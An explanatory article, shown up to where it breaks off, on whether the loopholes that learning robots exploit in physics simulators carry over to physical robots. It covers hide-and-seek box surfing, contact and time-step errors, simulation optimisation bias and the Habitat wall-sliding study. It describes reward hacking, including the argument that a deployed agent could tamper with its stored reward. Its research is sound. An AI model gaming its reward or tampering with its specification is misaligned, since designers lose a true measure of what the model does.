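# Do the loopholes that robots exploit in simulators carry over to physical robots?

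## What is a simulator exploit, and why might a real robot be different?

Researchers often train a robot first in a simulator, a program that computes how the robot and its surroundings move. A simulator exploit is a behaviour that scores well because of a flaw in the simulated world or in the scoring, but does not do what the designer intended. Simulated swimmers have gained speed from arithmetic errors, and video game characters have wiggled up vertical walls. Researchers later transfer much of what robots learn in simulation to physical machines, and it is not obvious whether the exploits carry over.

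### Policies, rewards and physics engines

Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Ant*, describe a four-legged robot weighing 1.2 kilograms that makes the basic terms concrete. At every step its sensors and an overhead camera supply 24 numbers: the angles and speeds of its eight joints, the rotation and acceleration of its body, and the direction in which it should go. The learned rule that turns those numbers into commands for the joints is the policy. A program then computes a reward, a number that scores the latest step:

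r(t) = [p(t) − p(t−1)] · u(t)

Here p(t) is the robot's position on the floor at step t, and u(t) is an arrow of length one in the desired direction. A step that moves the robot four centimetres in that direction earns a reward of 0.04, and the same step backwards earns −0.04. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries actions, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. The Open Ant learned to walk from scratch in about an hour with either of two quite different algorithms.

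Evolutionary search reaches a similar result by keeping a population of candidate policies or body designs, scoring each one with a fitness function, and filling the next generation with altered copies of the best. For a legged robot, the fitness function might be the distance it walks before it falls, as Lehman, Clune and colleagues explain in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). In both methods, the designer's wishes influence the outcome only through the score.

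A simulator's core is its physics engine. From the positions, speeds and forces at one instant, the engine computes where everything will be a fraction of a second later, then repeats the calculation. It must also detect when two bodies touch and compute the force that keeps them apart. Both calculations are approximate. Lehman and colleagues describe a case from Nick Cheney's work on soft simulated creatures, in which the engine reduced computation by taking longer time steps for creatures with few cells. Evolution then produced creatures with only a few cells. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between one step and the next, before the engine detected any contact. The engine then pushed the cells back out, which gave the creatures energy they had not generated and let them vibrate across the floor.

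Researchers tolerate such errors because real robots are slow, expensive and breakable. The parts of an Open Ant cost about $2,200, and its motors wear and overheat. A simulated robot costs almost nothing to break and can often practise much faster than real time. The drawback is the reality gap, the difference between how a policy performs in simulation and on a real machine. According to the survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), some gap is inevitable because simulations consist of abstractions and approximations. The gap can be wide even in standard test problems. The popular simulated ant on which Lupu and colleagues modelled their robot is about 75 centimetres tall but weighs only 0.9 kilograms, which would be hard to achieve with ordinary materials. Its policy also receives the external forces on each part of its body, which are difficult to measure on hardware.

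### Hide-and-seek

The best-known simulator exploits come from *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), an OpenAI paper that trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, a physics engine. Each agent was a sphere that could push itself around, turn, grab the nearest object and lock an object in place. One to three hiders faced one to three seekers in an arena with walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. A game lasted 240 steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 96. After that, the hiders earned +1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 while a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers earned the opposite. Neither team was directly rewarded for using the boxes or ramps.

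After about 25 million games, the hiders were building forts out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers had learned to push a ramp against a fort and jump in. Ten million games later, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there before building. The researchers expected this to be the last stage. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers began moving a box to a locked ramp, climbing the ramp onto the box, and riding the box across the arena to the fort. The team called this box surfing. The hiders eventually responded by locking every box in advance, a stage that Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* places at 458 million games. Physical robots can't practice on this scale. Just to reach the stage where hiders lock the ramps, the standard set-up ran 31.7 billion simulated steps in 34 hours, or roughly 260,000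 a second.

Box surfing works because the agents' movement action applied a force directly to their own bodies, whether or not they were on the ground. An agent that stood on a box, held on to it and pushed itself forward therefore took the box along. A person on a crate cannot do this, because her legs push the crate backwards as hard as they push her forwards, and if she is holding on to the crate the two pushes cancel. MuJoCo may well have computed the consequences of the agent's force correctly, but the force itself was unrealistic because it had no source. A physical robot could, in principle, surf on a box if it had a real source of thrust, such as a propeller on its back.

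The hiders found a trick that no propeller would help with. As Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, recount, they learned to push a ramp into the corner of the play area at just the right angle, so that it went through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. This one did rely on the engine's treatment of contact. (Quanta Magazine had told its readers that the simulator ruled out such impossibilities as agents walking through walls. Ramps were evidently another matter.)

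An earlier version of the arena had no outer boundary, and there the hiders won by a third method. During their head start they grabbed a piece of wall, then backed away from the seekers indefinitely, hidden behind it. The team put walls around the play area and added a penalty of 10 points for straying too far outside it. This strategy doesn't depend on any error in the simulator's physics, so people could do the same with a sheet of plywood in a large enough field.

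OpenAI wrote in its post on the project that agents "quite often" find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine. But the hide-and-seek agents never had physical bodies, so the experiment cannot show which of these exploits would carry over to a real robot.

### What an exploit depends on

All of this falls under specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) at the AI company DeepMind define in their post *Specification gaming* as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Many researchers call it reward hacking. Dharna and colleagues sort their cases by whether the flaw lies in the reward or in the learning environment, and concede that the boundary is fuzzy. This division is useful for repairing the flaw, but whether a behaviour could survive on a physical robot depends more on which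 of three things it relies on.

An exploit of the physics scores well only because the simulator computes motion or contact wrongly. An exploit of the measurement scores well because a sensor, program or person measures the result wrongly. An exploit of the stated goal is physically possible and correctly measured, but the goal as written differs from what the designers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues describe an example of the last kind, in which a simulated arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. Picking the block up and placing it is hard, so the arm flipped it over, which left the bottom face on top.

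| What the exploit depends on | Example from simulation | What it would need on a real machine |
|---|---|---|
| The simulated physics | Hiders push a ramp out through a solid wall | A solid wall that lets a solid ramp through |
| The measurement of success | A claw hovers between the camera and an object, so that a human judge sees a grasp | A judge with the same blind spot, such as a single camera and few cues to depth |
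| The stated goal | An arm flips a block to raise its bottom face | An arm that can flip a block, and a reward that still counts the height of that face |

The same simulator can produce some exploits that come from a poorly chosen goal and others that come from faulty physics. Lehman and colleagues describe both in the virtual creatures that the computer scientist Karl Sims evolved in 1994, whose bodies and controllers developed together. On land, fitness was average speed over a ten-second life, and Sims got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some with a somersault to carry them further. A real tower would also pick up speed as it fell, so the fault was in the goal. In water, the creatures twitched small body parts very fast. The physics engine calculated motion in steps, which was accurate enough at ordinary speeds, but at high speeds the errors accumulated and drove the creatures forward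 with energy they could not have gained in a real pool.

Some exploits are hard to classify. Box surfing doesn't fit neatly in the first row of the table, because its false premise was about how the agents propel themselves, and someone could build a machine for which that premise is true. So the practical test for any trick is whether the real machine supplies what the trick needs.

### Two expectations about real robots

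Exploits that depend on errors in a simulator's physics, such as rounding errors or missed collisions, should not work on a physical robot, because those errors don't occur in the real world. A robot that learns to walk directly on hardware, as the one built by Lupu and colleagues did, has no simulator errors to exploit. This reasoning is hard to dispute for physics exploits, but it does not cover the other two rows of the table, since a badly placed camera or a carelessly worded goal is just as possible in a real laboratory.

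Krakovna and colleagues make the opposing argument in the DeepMind post. They begin with a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They acknowledge that such cases may seem irrelevant to the real world, "where there are no simulator bugs", but argue that the underlying problem is "a failure of abstraction that can be exploited by the agent". They define "task specification" broadly, to include the choice of training environment as well as the reward, so they count the designers' incorrect assumptions about the simulator's physics as a misspecification of the task. People who deploy a system in the real world make assumptions too. They give the example of a system that optimises traffic, whose designers assume that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security holes. A capable enough agent might find one.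 The designers need never have stated the assumption, or even thought of it, and they are likely to make more such assumptions as the task becomes more complex.

According to the post, an agent in a sandboxed simulator cannot affect the specification itself, but this assumption fails outside the simulator. In the real world, a reward function is stored on a physical computer or in somebody's head, and an agent may be able to affect it there. If so, leaving the simulator removes one source of loopholes but adds another. For example, a simulator can read a robot's exact position, but the physical Open Ant's reward comes from a webcam that follows markers, so anything that caused a tracking error would change the reward.

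This argument is an analogy, and its real-world example is hypothetical. The loopholes in that example are software bugs, which are very different from friction and contact. The post gives no example of a physical robot finding a hole in its designers' assumptions, and it doesn't claim that the leg-hooking walker would slide across a real floor.

The two expectations can both be true because they concern different questions. The first is whether a particular trick transfers, which an engineer can test by taking the policy that learned the trick in simulation and running it on a robot. The second is whether the same kind of failure recurs, with different tricks suited to real cameras, motors and floors. Running old policies on new hardware will not settle the second question, because a policy that was trained in simulation and then frozen can use only what it has already learned. Finding new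 loopholes requires a learning or evolutionary algorithm that keeps optimising against results from the real machine.

### The anecdote collections

Most discussions of the subject draw on two collections of stories. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on digital evolution mailing lists, received 90 submissions, and published 32 from the work of more than 50 researchers. They sorted the stories into misspecified fitness functions, bugs that evolution uncovered, solutions better than anyone expected, and convergence with biology. Dharna and colleagues wrote a deliberate sequel that covers machine learning in general. It presents 26 anecdotes from the work of over 100 researchers, including 16 that are newly documented and told first-hand by the scientists involved.

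Both groups checked their stories carefully, and the collections are good evidence that exploits happen in many kinds of system. They are poor evidence of how often exploits happen, because the editors chose surprising cases and nobody counted the uneventful runs. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers as a next step. They also point out that papers usually report only the final, successful experiment, which leaves out failures like these.

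The collections contain fewer cases of physical robots than their reputation suggests, since most of their robot stories took place in simulation. The clearest exceptions in the first collection are two-wheeled light-seeking robots built by Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici, and experiments by Sara Mitri and colleagues that used both real and simulated robots. In the second collection, the claw, a humanoid that moved without using its feet, and a robot-control experiment with colluding agents were all simulated. Its cases on physical hardware involve an electronic circuit and a fusion reactor.

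## Why does optimisation find a simulator's errors?

A learning algorithm keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and a behaviour can score well either because it is good or because the simulator scores it too highly. The algorithm can therefore exploit an error without recognising it. The more candidates it compares, the more the highest score tends to overstate how good that behaviour really is.

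### Why the best score is too high

Suppose an engineer simulates 100 gaits for a walking robot, each of which would move the real robot at exactly 1.0 metres per second. The simulator's errors in estimating these speeds are independent and follow a bell curve, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s. The largest of the 100 errors will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above zero, so the gait that looks fastest will appear to reach about 1.5 m/s, but the real robot will still walk at 1.0 m/s. The overestimate comes from picking the highest of the 100 estimates, since the individual estimates were unbiased.

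*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this also happens in decisions generally. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated. With three equally good options, the expected overestimate is 0.85 standard deviations, and it grows slowly as more options are added. In the walking example, the best of 10 gaits appears to walk at 1.3 m/s, the best of 10,000 at almost 1.8 m/s, and the best of a million at almost 2.0 m/s.

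Real gaits differ in quality, so choosing the gait with the best score is still worthwhile. If the true speeds vary too, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, the best-looking gait of 100 appears to walk at 1.56 m/s but really walks at about 1.11 m/s. Choosing it gains some real speed, but four fifths of the apparent improvement is error.

Simulators are worse than this example in two respects. First, their errors repeat. If the engineer had timed real gaits with an unreliable stopwatch, timing the winner again would probably show that it had been lucky. A simulator run again from the same starting point usually gives the same wrong speed, so an algorithm can build on the error by varying the winner slightly and keeping the variants whose speed the simulator overestimates even more. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) reports the same effect in neural-network simulators.

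Simulator errors also rarely follow a bell curve. Suppose a simulator is almost perfect for most gaits, but one gait in 10,000 triggers a bug that adds 5 m/s to the robot's speed. An engineer who checks 100 gaits has about a 1% chance of seeing the bug. A search through 100,000 gaits will almost certainly find a gait that triggers it, and that gait will easily beat the others. A simulator can therefore pass every test its designers think of and still contain an error that training exploits.

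### Simulation optimisation bias

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, give a formal version of the selection effect for robots. They describe a simulator by a list of parameters ξ, such as masses, friction coefficients and time delays. Nobody knows the true values exactly, so they treat ξ as a random draw from a distribution. Let J(θ, ξ) be the expected return, or total reward, of a policy with parameters θ in simulator ξ. The goal is a policy with a high average over the whole distribution:

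J(θ) = E[J(θ, ξ)]

Nobody can run infinitely many simulators, so training uses n of them and averages the results:

Ĵₙ(θ) = (1/n) · [J(θ, ξ₁) + … + J(θ, ξₙ)]

For a policy fixed in advance, this estimate is correct on average. The trouble starts when an algorithm searches for the policy that maximises it. The simulation optimisation bias is

b = E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max J(θ)

where both maxima run over all policies. The first term is the winner's score on the sampled simulators, averaged over all the samples that chance might have produced. The second is the best score that any policy could achieve over the whole distribution.

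The bias cannot be negative. Let θ* be the policy that is best over the whole distribution. On any particular sample, the winner scores at least as well as θ*, since otherwise θ* would have won. Averaging over samples gives

E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] ≥ E[Ĵₙ(θ*)] = J(θ*) = max J(θ)

This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of the maxima is never less than the maximum of the averages. The bias is zero only if θ* is at least tied for best on essentially every sample.

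Adding simulators never increases the bias. Leaving out each of n + 1 simulators in turn gives n + 1 groups of size n, and a policy's average score over all the simulators equals the average of its scores on these groups. The highest score that a single policy can reach over all the simulators is therefore no greater than the average of the groups' highest scores, which may come from different policies. Each group is a random sample of n simulators, so its highest score is E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] on average. Hence E[max Ĵₙ₊₁(θ)] ≤ E[max Ĵₙ(θ)], and the second term of b does not depend on n.

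In a small example, half of all possible floors are rough and half are slippery. Gait A walks at 1.2 m/s on rough floors and 0.6 m/s on slippery ones, and gait B does the reverse, so both average 0.9 m/s across all floors. With one simulated floor, the better-scoring gait always scores 1.2 m/s, a bias of 0.3 m/s above its true average. The bias averages 0.15 m/s with two floors, 0.11 with four and about 0.02 with a hundred.

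Muratore and colleagues give another example, in which a catapult fires a passenger straight up from either Mars or Venus. The passenger can adjust the spring and wants to fly as low as possible, but doesn't know which planet it is. If the passenger picks the setting that does best on 30 sampled planets, the predicted height is on average about 0.91 metres lower than any setting can really achieve. The gap between the predicted height and the real one will on average be at least that large, because the setting that looks best on 30 samples is usually not the best one overall.

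This result assumes that the real world is one more draw from the distribution that produced the simulators, so it doesn't cover an error that every simulator shares. Suppose gait C walks at 0.5 m/s in reality, but a bug in the physics engine makes it walk at 1.5 m/s on every simulated floor. Gait C then scores best on every sample, however many floors the designers add. The formula gives a bias of exactly zero because C is the best policy over the distribution of simulators, but the real robot walks at a third of the predicted speed.

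In a later paper, *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization*, Muratore, Eilers and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that optimistic bias causes more trouble when the model leaves out physical phenomena. Varying the masses and friction coefficients does not add the missing phenomena, so it matters which errors are built into the engines.

### Contact

Solid bodies do not overlap. They push on each other only when they touch, and they never pull unless they are stuck together. If d is the gap between two bodies and f is the force pushing them apart, then d ≥ 0, f ≥ 0 and d · f = 0. This rule, the Signorini condition, allows no force while there is a gap and any amount of force once it closes. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) explains that this sudden jump makes contact hard to compute.

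A common simplification replaces the hard surface with a stiff spring, which pushes harder the deeper a body sinks in. With a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, a 1 kg body at rest sinks about one millimetre, which does little harm because the floor is only slightly soft. But the same spring, pressed in by two centimetres, stores 2 joules, enough to throw the body 20 centimetres into the air. In reality, something must do the work of pressing it in. In a simulator, a body can move into the surface between two contact checks without anything doing that work, as Nick Cheney's vibrating soft creatures did. For example, a foot moving at 2 m/s travels 8 millimetres in a time step of 4 milliseconds.

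Overlap also occurs because engines often stop solving for the contact forces before they reach an exact answer, as Abuelsamen (2026) points out in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a survey of robot hands and the simulators that train them. Abuelsamen adds that an engine may save computation by wrapping a hollow object in a simple convex shell, which fills the hollow with invisible material. A simulated finger can then press on a surface that the real object does not have. *ConCent* (2026), a method for teaching a robot from one real demonstration, ties training to the contacts in that demonstration so that reinforcement learning cannot exploit contacts that never occur in reality.

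Current benchmarks still contain these errors. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) recorded every physics step while robot policies attempted standard simulated tasks. In one episode, the robot put a 10-gram can in a basket and let go. The physics engine, PhysX, then registered the can as overlapping the basket's thin wall and pushed the can out within a single step. The can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 m/s, a gain of 2.4 joules, while no part of the robot was touching it.

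In the cases that Zhou and colleagues traced, the can and the wall were not touching. PhysX 5.3.1 treats very small triangles as degenerate when it computes distances, and small pieces of a thin wall fall below its threshold. The smaller threshold in version 5.4.0 removed all 20 false contacts that the team tested. They also placed the can at 300 resting positions in the basket, without a robot. PhysX threw it out from 91% of them. MuJoCo, the engine behind the hide-and-seek experiment, threw it out from 5%, because it took about 39 milliseconds to remove the overlap.

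The errors in this audit mostly hurt the policies. On the five tasks where the problem was concentrated, 40 of one policy's 44 failures contained a suspicious ejection. Zhou and colleagues were testing finished policies, so no algorithm was selecting for ejections. If a search had rewarded policies for how far a can travels, the same false contact would have greatly raised their scores.

### Time steps

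The way an engine steps through time can create energy even when the force law is correct. The simplest method is forward Euler. It uses the position x and velocity v at the start of a step to compute both values at the end. For a body on an undamped spring that oscillates at ω radians per second, with a step of length Δt:

x' = x + vΔt

v' = v − ω²xΔt

The energy per kilogram is ½(v² + ω²x²). When we insert the new values, the terms containing x · v cancel, leaving the old energy multiplied by 1 + (ωΔt)². The simulated spring therefore gains energy at every step, whereas a real spring's energy would stay constant.

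A 1 kg body on the 10,000 N/m spring has ω = 100. With a step of one millisecond, ωΔt is 0.1 and the energy grows by 1% per step. After 100 steps (0.1 seconds), the body has 2.7 times its initial energy, and after a full second it has about 21,000 times as much. Halving the step slows the growth, but the energy still rises by 65% in the first 0.1 seconds.

Current engines mostly avoid this error. Most simulators use symplectic (or semi-implicit) Euler, according to *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026). It updates the velocity first, then uses the new velocity to update the position. For the same spring, this change keeps the energy within about 5% of a constant value indefinitely. The method becomes unstable only when ωΔt exceeds 2. Le Lidec and colleagues note that some engines offer implicit methods that stay stable even with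 very stiff forces.

That good behaviour depends on the spring always being attached, but a floor pushes only while something is touching it. Suppose a 1 kg body hits an undamped floor of stiffness 90,000 N/m at 1 m/s, with a time step of 4 milliseconds and no gravity. If the body reaches the surface at the start of a time step, symplectic Euler sends it back at about 1.25 m/s, with 55% more energy. If it arrives halfway through a time step, it leaves at 0.84 m/s, with 29% less. A gait whose feet happened to reach the floor at the start of time steps could gain energy with every footfall. Real physics engines add damping and solve for contact forces in ways that suppress much of this effect, so the example illustrates the mechanism but gives little indication of its usual size.

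### Friction, motors and unsupported forces

Coulomb's law, the standard model of dry friction, limits the friction force to μ times the force pressing the surfaces together, where μ is the friction coefficient. When the surfaces slide, friction acts directly against the motion. Plotted in three dimensions, the permitted forces form a cone. Some engines replace the cone with a four-sided pyramid, which is easier to compute. In the version that Le Lidec and colleagues describe, the pyramid allows 41% more friction toward its corners than toward its sides. When they slid a simulated cube straight ahead, it veered sideways. A walking robot could get extra grip in such a simulator by pushing off diagonally, but a real floor would not provide that extra grip.

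Other engines keep the cone but relax the rule that links force to distance, which makes the calculation a convex problem with a single best answer for the motion. As a result, sliding bodies rise off the surface and float at a height of about μ × sliding speed × Δt. For a body sliding at 1 m/s with μ = 0.5 and a step of 4 milliseconds, that is 2 millimetres. Many of these engines also soften the contacts, which removes true static friction. In an example from Beker and colleagues, a pen held between two fingers slowly slips down however hard the fingers press.

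A shorter time step reduces some of these errors. Le Lidec and colleagues found that the drift caused by floating shrank in proportion to the step. But a shorter step doesn't reduce errors caused by wrong assumptions about the robot itself. Box surfing in hide-and-seek, which relied on a force with no source, would have worked just as well no matter how short the step was.

Idealised motors cause the same kind of problem. A simple simulated motor immediately delivers whatever torque the policy commands, for any length of time. A real motor responds after a delay, weakens at high speed and heats up, and its gears have some play. A policy that reverses its joints dozens of times a second may therefore work only in the simulator, even if the physics engine solves every equation perfectly. Designers can add these limits to the model if they know about them.

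### What current engines do

Beker and colleagues compare the contact calculations in widely used engines. They caution that every engine customises its method, so the categories are approximate.

| Engine | Treatment of contact | Main errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo, Drake | Convex problem with softened contacts | Bodies sink under load, sliding bodies float, held objects creep |
| Chrono | Convex problem without softening | Sliding bodies float |
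| PhysX, ODE, DART, and Bullet in some settings | Pyramid in place of the friction cone | Grip depends on direction |
| Kamino, Simple | Full contact law at each step | Errors from the time step and from stopping the calculation early |

The sources disagree about whether RaiSim, a physics engine popular for legged robots, solves the full contact law. Beker and colleagues list it among the engines that do, but Le Lidec and colleagues, who rebuilt its solver, found that its friction does not always directly oppose sliding.

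A simulator's errors also depend on how its engine calculates contact forces. PhysX, ODE and Bullet commonly work through the contacts one at a time and repeat the sweep until the forces roughly agree. Each sweep takes little compute, but the method works poorly when a heavy body rests on a light one. In a deliberately extreme test by Le Lidec and colleagues, with a one-tonne cube on top of a one-gram cube, solvers of this type never reached a valid answer. MuJoCo and Drake use Newton's method, which solves for all the contacts together and works much better in such cases.

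Some of these choices have historical causes. *From Compliant to Rigid Contact Simulation* (2024) notes that ODE and Bullet began as graphics software, and graphics mainly needs motion that looks consistent. Reinforcement learning also needs speed. Beker and colleagues call softened convex models the default choice for reinforcement learning because these models always have exactly one solution, which an engine can find quickly. They advise against using them for work that demands physical fidelity. In practice, many researchers use PhysX instead. Isaac Gym runs on PhysX, and 35 of the papers that Abuelsamen examined used Isaac Gym for training.

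The size of the errors in a typical training run is hard to estimate. Abuelsamen found that no paper introducing an engine states the engine's default time step, and none of the surveyed papers reports how deep a fingertip sinks into the object it is gripping. The survey also describes an older test in which researchers lengthened the time step until a simulated hand dropped the capsule it was holding. The longest workable step differed by a factor of 500 across four engines. MuJoCo did best, though its own developers ran the test.

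Le Lidec and colleagues ran the same controller for a four-legged robot under several contact models. On flat ground with good grip, the choice of model hardly affected the robot's speed. On bumpy, slippery ground the speeds soon diverged, because the models differ mainly in how they treat sliding. This controller was designed to walk at a set speed, and its objective did not reward sliding. When sliding does increase the reward, a learning algorithm will produce more of it, so a simulator's accuracy on ordinary walking is a poor guide to its accuracy on the gaits that training produces.

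## What happens when a robot that relies on false physics meets the real world?

In the best-measured case, the simulator lets a robot that drives into a wall slide along it instead of stopping. Several popular simulators have this error, which is much cruder than a missed collision or an unstable spring. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, trained navigation policies in one of these simulators, then ran them on a physical robot that stops when it hits something.

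### Sliding along walls

The simulator was Habitat, in which a virtual robot moves through 3D scans of real buildings. Its designers chose sliding deliberately. *Habitat* (2019), the paper that introduced the simulator, presents sliding as a more realistic way to handle collisions, since a robot that hits an obstacle can still make partial progress. According to *Integrating Egocentric Localization for More Realistic Point-Goal Navigation Agents* (2020), the idea came from game engines, where sliding gives players smoother control. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) lists four other simulators with the same default: MINOS, DeepMind Lab, AI2-THOR and the first version of Gibson.

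Suppose a robot hits a wall at 45 degrees and its policy commands a forward move of 25 centimetres. If the simulator cancels only the part of the motion that points into the wall, the robot still slides about 18 centimetres along it. The policy can repeat the command and follow the wall to its end without turning. A policy trained in this simulator gains little by steering accurately around obstacles.

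Sliding also shortened the distance that Habitat recorded. A standard score for navigation, success weighted by path length (SPL), compares the robot's path with the shortest possible one:

SPL = (1/N) · Σ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ* / max(ℓᵢ, ℓᵢ*)

Here N is the number of runs, Sᵢ is 1 if run i reached the goal and 0 otherwise, ℓᵢ is the measured length of the robot's path, and ℓᵢ* is the length of the shortest path that avoids the obstacles. A robot that reaches its goal in 12.5 metres when the shortest path is 10 metres scores 0.8 for that run.

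Habitat measured ℓᵢ by adding up the straight-line distances between the robot's positions before and after each action. Imagine a robot that is touching one side of a box, close to a corner, when its policy commands a forward move. The robot slides 10 centimetres along the side, clears the corner and continues diagonally for another 10. It has travelled 20 centimetres, but its start and end points are only 18.5 centimetres apart, and the line between them passes through the box. Habitat counts 18.5. The saving at one corner is small, but it can make up for detours elsewhere, and Kadian and colleagues describe paths that were "better than optimal". (The maximum in the formula keeps the score from rising above 1.)

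The policies therefore benefited from two flaws. The sliding was false physics, and the shortened path was a measurement error. Recording the robot's position more often would have fixed the path length but not stopped the sliding.

The physical robot, a small wheeled machine called LoCoBot, has bump sensors that force it to stop on contact and turn away before it can continue. Some of the difference between the simulator and the physical robot therefore comes from a safety rule and has little to do with friction. A shopping trolley pushed into a wall at a shallow angle does slide along it, and a robot with castors and no bump sensors might do the same.

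### Nine policies in a room and its replica

Kadian and colleagues gave the robot the distance and direction of a goal. It could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 30 degrees left or right, or stop. A run succeeded if the robot stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal. Runs of more than 200 actions counted as failures, and the team limited collisions to 40 per run to protect the robot. A laser scanner, mounted in place of LoCoBot's usual arm, located the robot with an average error of about 7 centimetres.

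The test room measured 6.5 by 10 metres. The team set up three arrangements of tall cardboard boxes, scanned each with a 3D camera and loaded the scans into Habitat as replicas. They ran each of nine policies on five trips per arrangement, three times per trip, in both the real room and the replica. The 405 real runs took 40.5 hours, while the 405 simulated runs took less than a minute.

All nine policies had trained for 500 million steps in 72 other scanned buildings. Each used input from a colour camera, a depth camera, or a neural network that estimated depth from colour images. For each type of input, the team trained one policy with sliding and perfectly accurate motion, and two without sliding but with random errors in how far the robot moved or turned. One of these two trained with errors as large as those measured on real LoCoBots, and the other with errors half that size.

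The team then measured how well a policy's score in the replica predicted its score in the room, using the Pearson correlation across the nine policies. This correlation is 1 if the real scores rise in a straight line with the simulated ones and 0 if there is no linear relation. They first used the settings of the public competition Habitat Challenge 2019, which had sliding on. They then switched sliding off in the replica without retraining any policy.

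| Agreement between replica and real room | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation for success | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation for SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of policies in the wrong order by SPL | 9 of 36 | 5 of 36 |

With sliding on, almost every policy reached the goal nearly every time in the replica, while success on the robot varied widely. A competition under those settings could have picked the wrong winner. Both columns use the same policies, rooms and perfectly accurate simulated motion, so the sliding setting must account for the difference between them.

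The improved figures are probably slightly too high. Kadian and colleagues tested 11 levels of motion error with sliding on and off, then reported the best of the 22 combinations on the same nine policies. Choosing the best combination this way tends to overstate the agreement, for the same reason that simulation optimisation bias overstates a policy's performance. The correlation was also sensitive to details unrelated to sliding, and fell by 23% when the team deleted 5% of the triangles in the scanned surfaces. But selection among 22 settings is unlikely to explain a change as large as the one from 0.18 to 0.844.

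These correlations show how well the replica works as a test, but not how much any policy relied on sliding, because clumsy policies will score too high in a simulator where collisions have little effect, whether or not they learned to slide.

### Did the sliding policies fail?

Kadian and colleagues write that policies that exploit sliding "fail disastrously" in the real world. *ObjectNav Revisited* repeats the phrase and attributes the finding to the same experiment. But the real-world SPL scores that Kadian and colleagues report for the nine policies are better than the phrase suggests.

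| Input | Trained with sliding, no motion errors | Trained without sliding, half-size errors | Trained without sliding, full-size errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth camera | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Depth estimated from colour | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Colour camera | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Average | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

The three policies that trained with sliding scored between 0.58 and 0.64 on the robot. The one with a colour camera clearly beat both colour-camera policies that trained without sliding. For each of the other two inputs, the sliding policy scored between the two policies that trained without sliding. On average, the sliding policies did as well as the three that trained without sliding and with full-size motion errors, and better than the remaining three.

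These results don't show that sliding is harmless or helpful in training, because the team changed sliding and motion errors together, so every policy trained with exactly one of the two. The half-size errors may have hurt the policies for reasons unrelated to walls. Kadian and colleagues suspect that their model of motion errors did not match the real robot, because the replica predicted reality best with no motion errors. Each cell in the table also comes from a single training run, and two runs with the same settings can produce noticeably different policies.

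The test room was also easy to navigate. It held a few large boxes with open floor between them, and a policy that seldom touches a wall loses little when it can't slide along one. The team also tested the same policies in simulation on cluttered scans of homes and offices, where contact is harder to avoid. With sliding on, the three sliding policies had an average SPL of 0.61, close to the 0.63 of the other six. With sliding off, those averages fell to 0.34 and 0.46. A test of the physical robot in a furnished flat might have given more support for the word "disastrously".

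Even so, these policies must have learned a good deal of genuine navigation. The team wrote a program that knew the full map, headed straight for the goal and followed any wall it met, without colliding or getting stuck. In the cluttered scans it scored an SPL of 0.46, compared with 0.59 for a policy with a depth camera that had trained without sliding. On trips longer than 10 metres the program scored 0.05. Following walls is not enough to reach most distant goals, so a policy that scored above 0.6 with sliding on was doing more than following walls.

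Bigazzi, Landi and colleagues (2021) also saw this problem on the same kind of robot, a LoCoBot. In *Out of the Box*, they trained a different navigation system in Habitat, and the simulated robot tended to run into obstacles even though its reward included a penalty for collisions. On a physical LoCoBot, such agents tended to get stuck as they tried to slide. The team changed the simulator so that a robot touching an obstacle could not move forward until it turned away, and the retrained agent became more cautious.

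This confirms that the failure happens, but Bigazzi and colleagues don't report how often. All 50 of their measured runs, in three furnished offices and a corridor, used the corrected agent, which reached its goal in 60% of them. Most of the failures they discuss involved finding the right door. Getting stuck on some walls is also compatible with the moderate averages in the table above, since a robot that sticks occasionally can still complete most of its trips.

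### Robots designed by coding agents

Sliding was a single false rule in a simulator that otherwise let policies learn to navigate. In a recent experiment that started from a simulator with many errors, the designs failed completely.

*RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026) asked AI coding agents to design small robots from a set of about 3,000 snap-together parts, including bricks, beams, gears, wheels and motors. The robots had to cross obstacles such as a ramp, a gap, a rope and a seesaw, each at three levels of difficulty. An agent submitted a list of parts and connections and a fixed schedule of motor commands. The robots had no sensors, so they could not correct themselves. To pass, a simulated robot had to reach the goal in time and stay upright for five seconds. It had to do so again when it started one millimetre off-centre and when its commands came 50 milliseconds late.

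The first version of the simulator used MuJoCo, with friction, joint strength and motor power taken from public data and estimates. Fifteen designs passed. The team built all 15 by hand and filmed 44 attempts, and no robot crossed its course.

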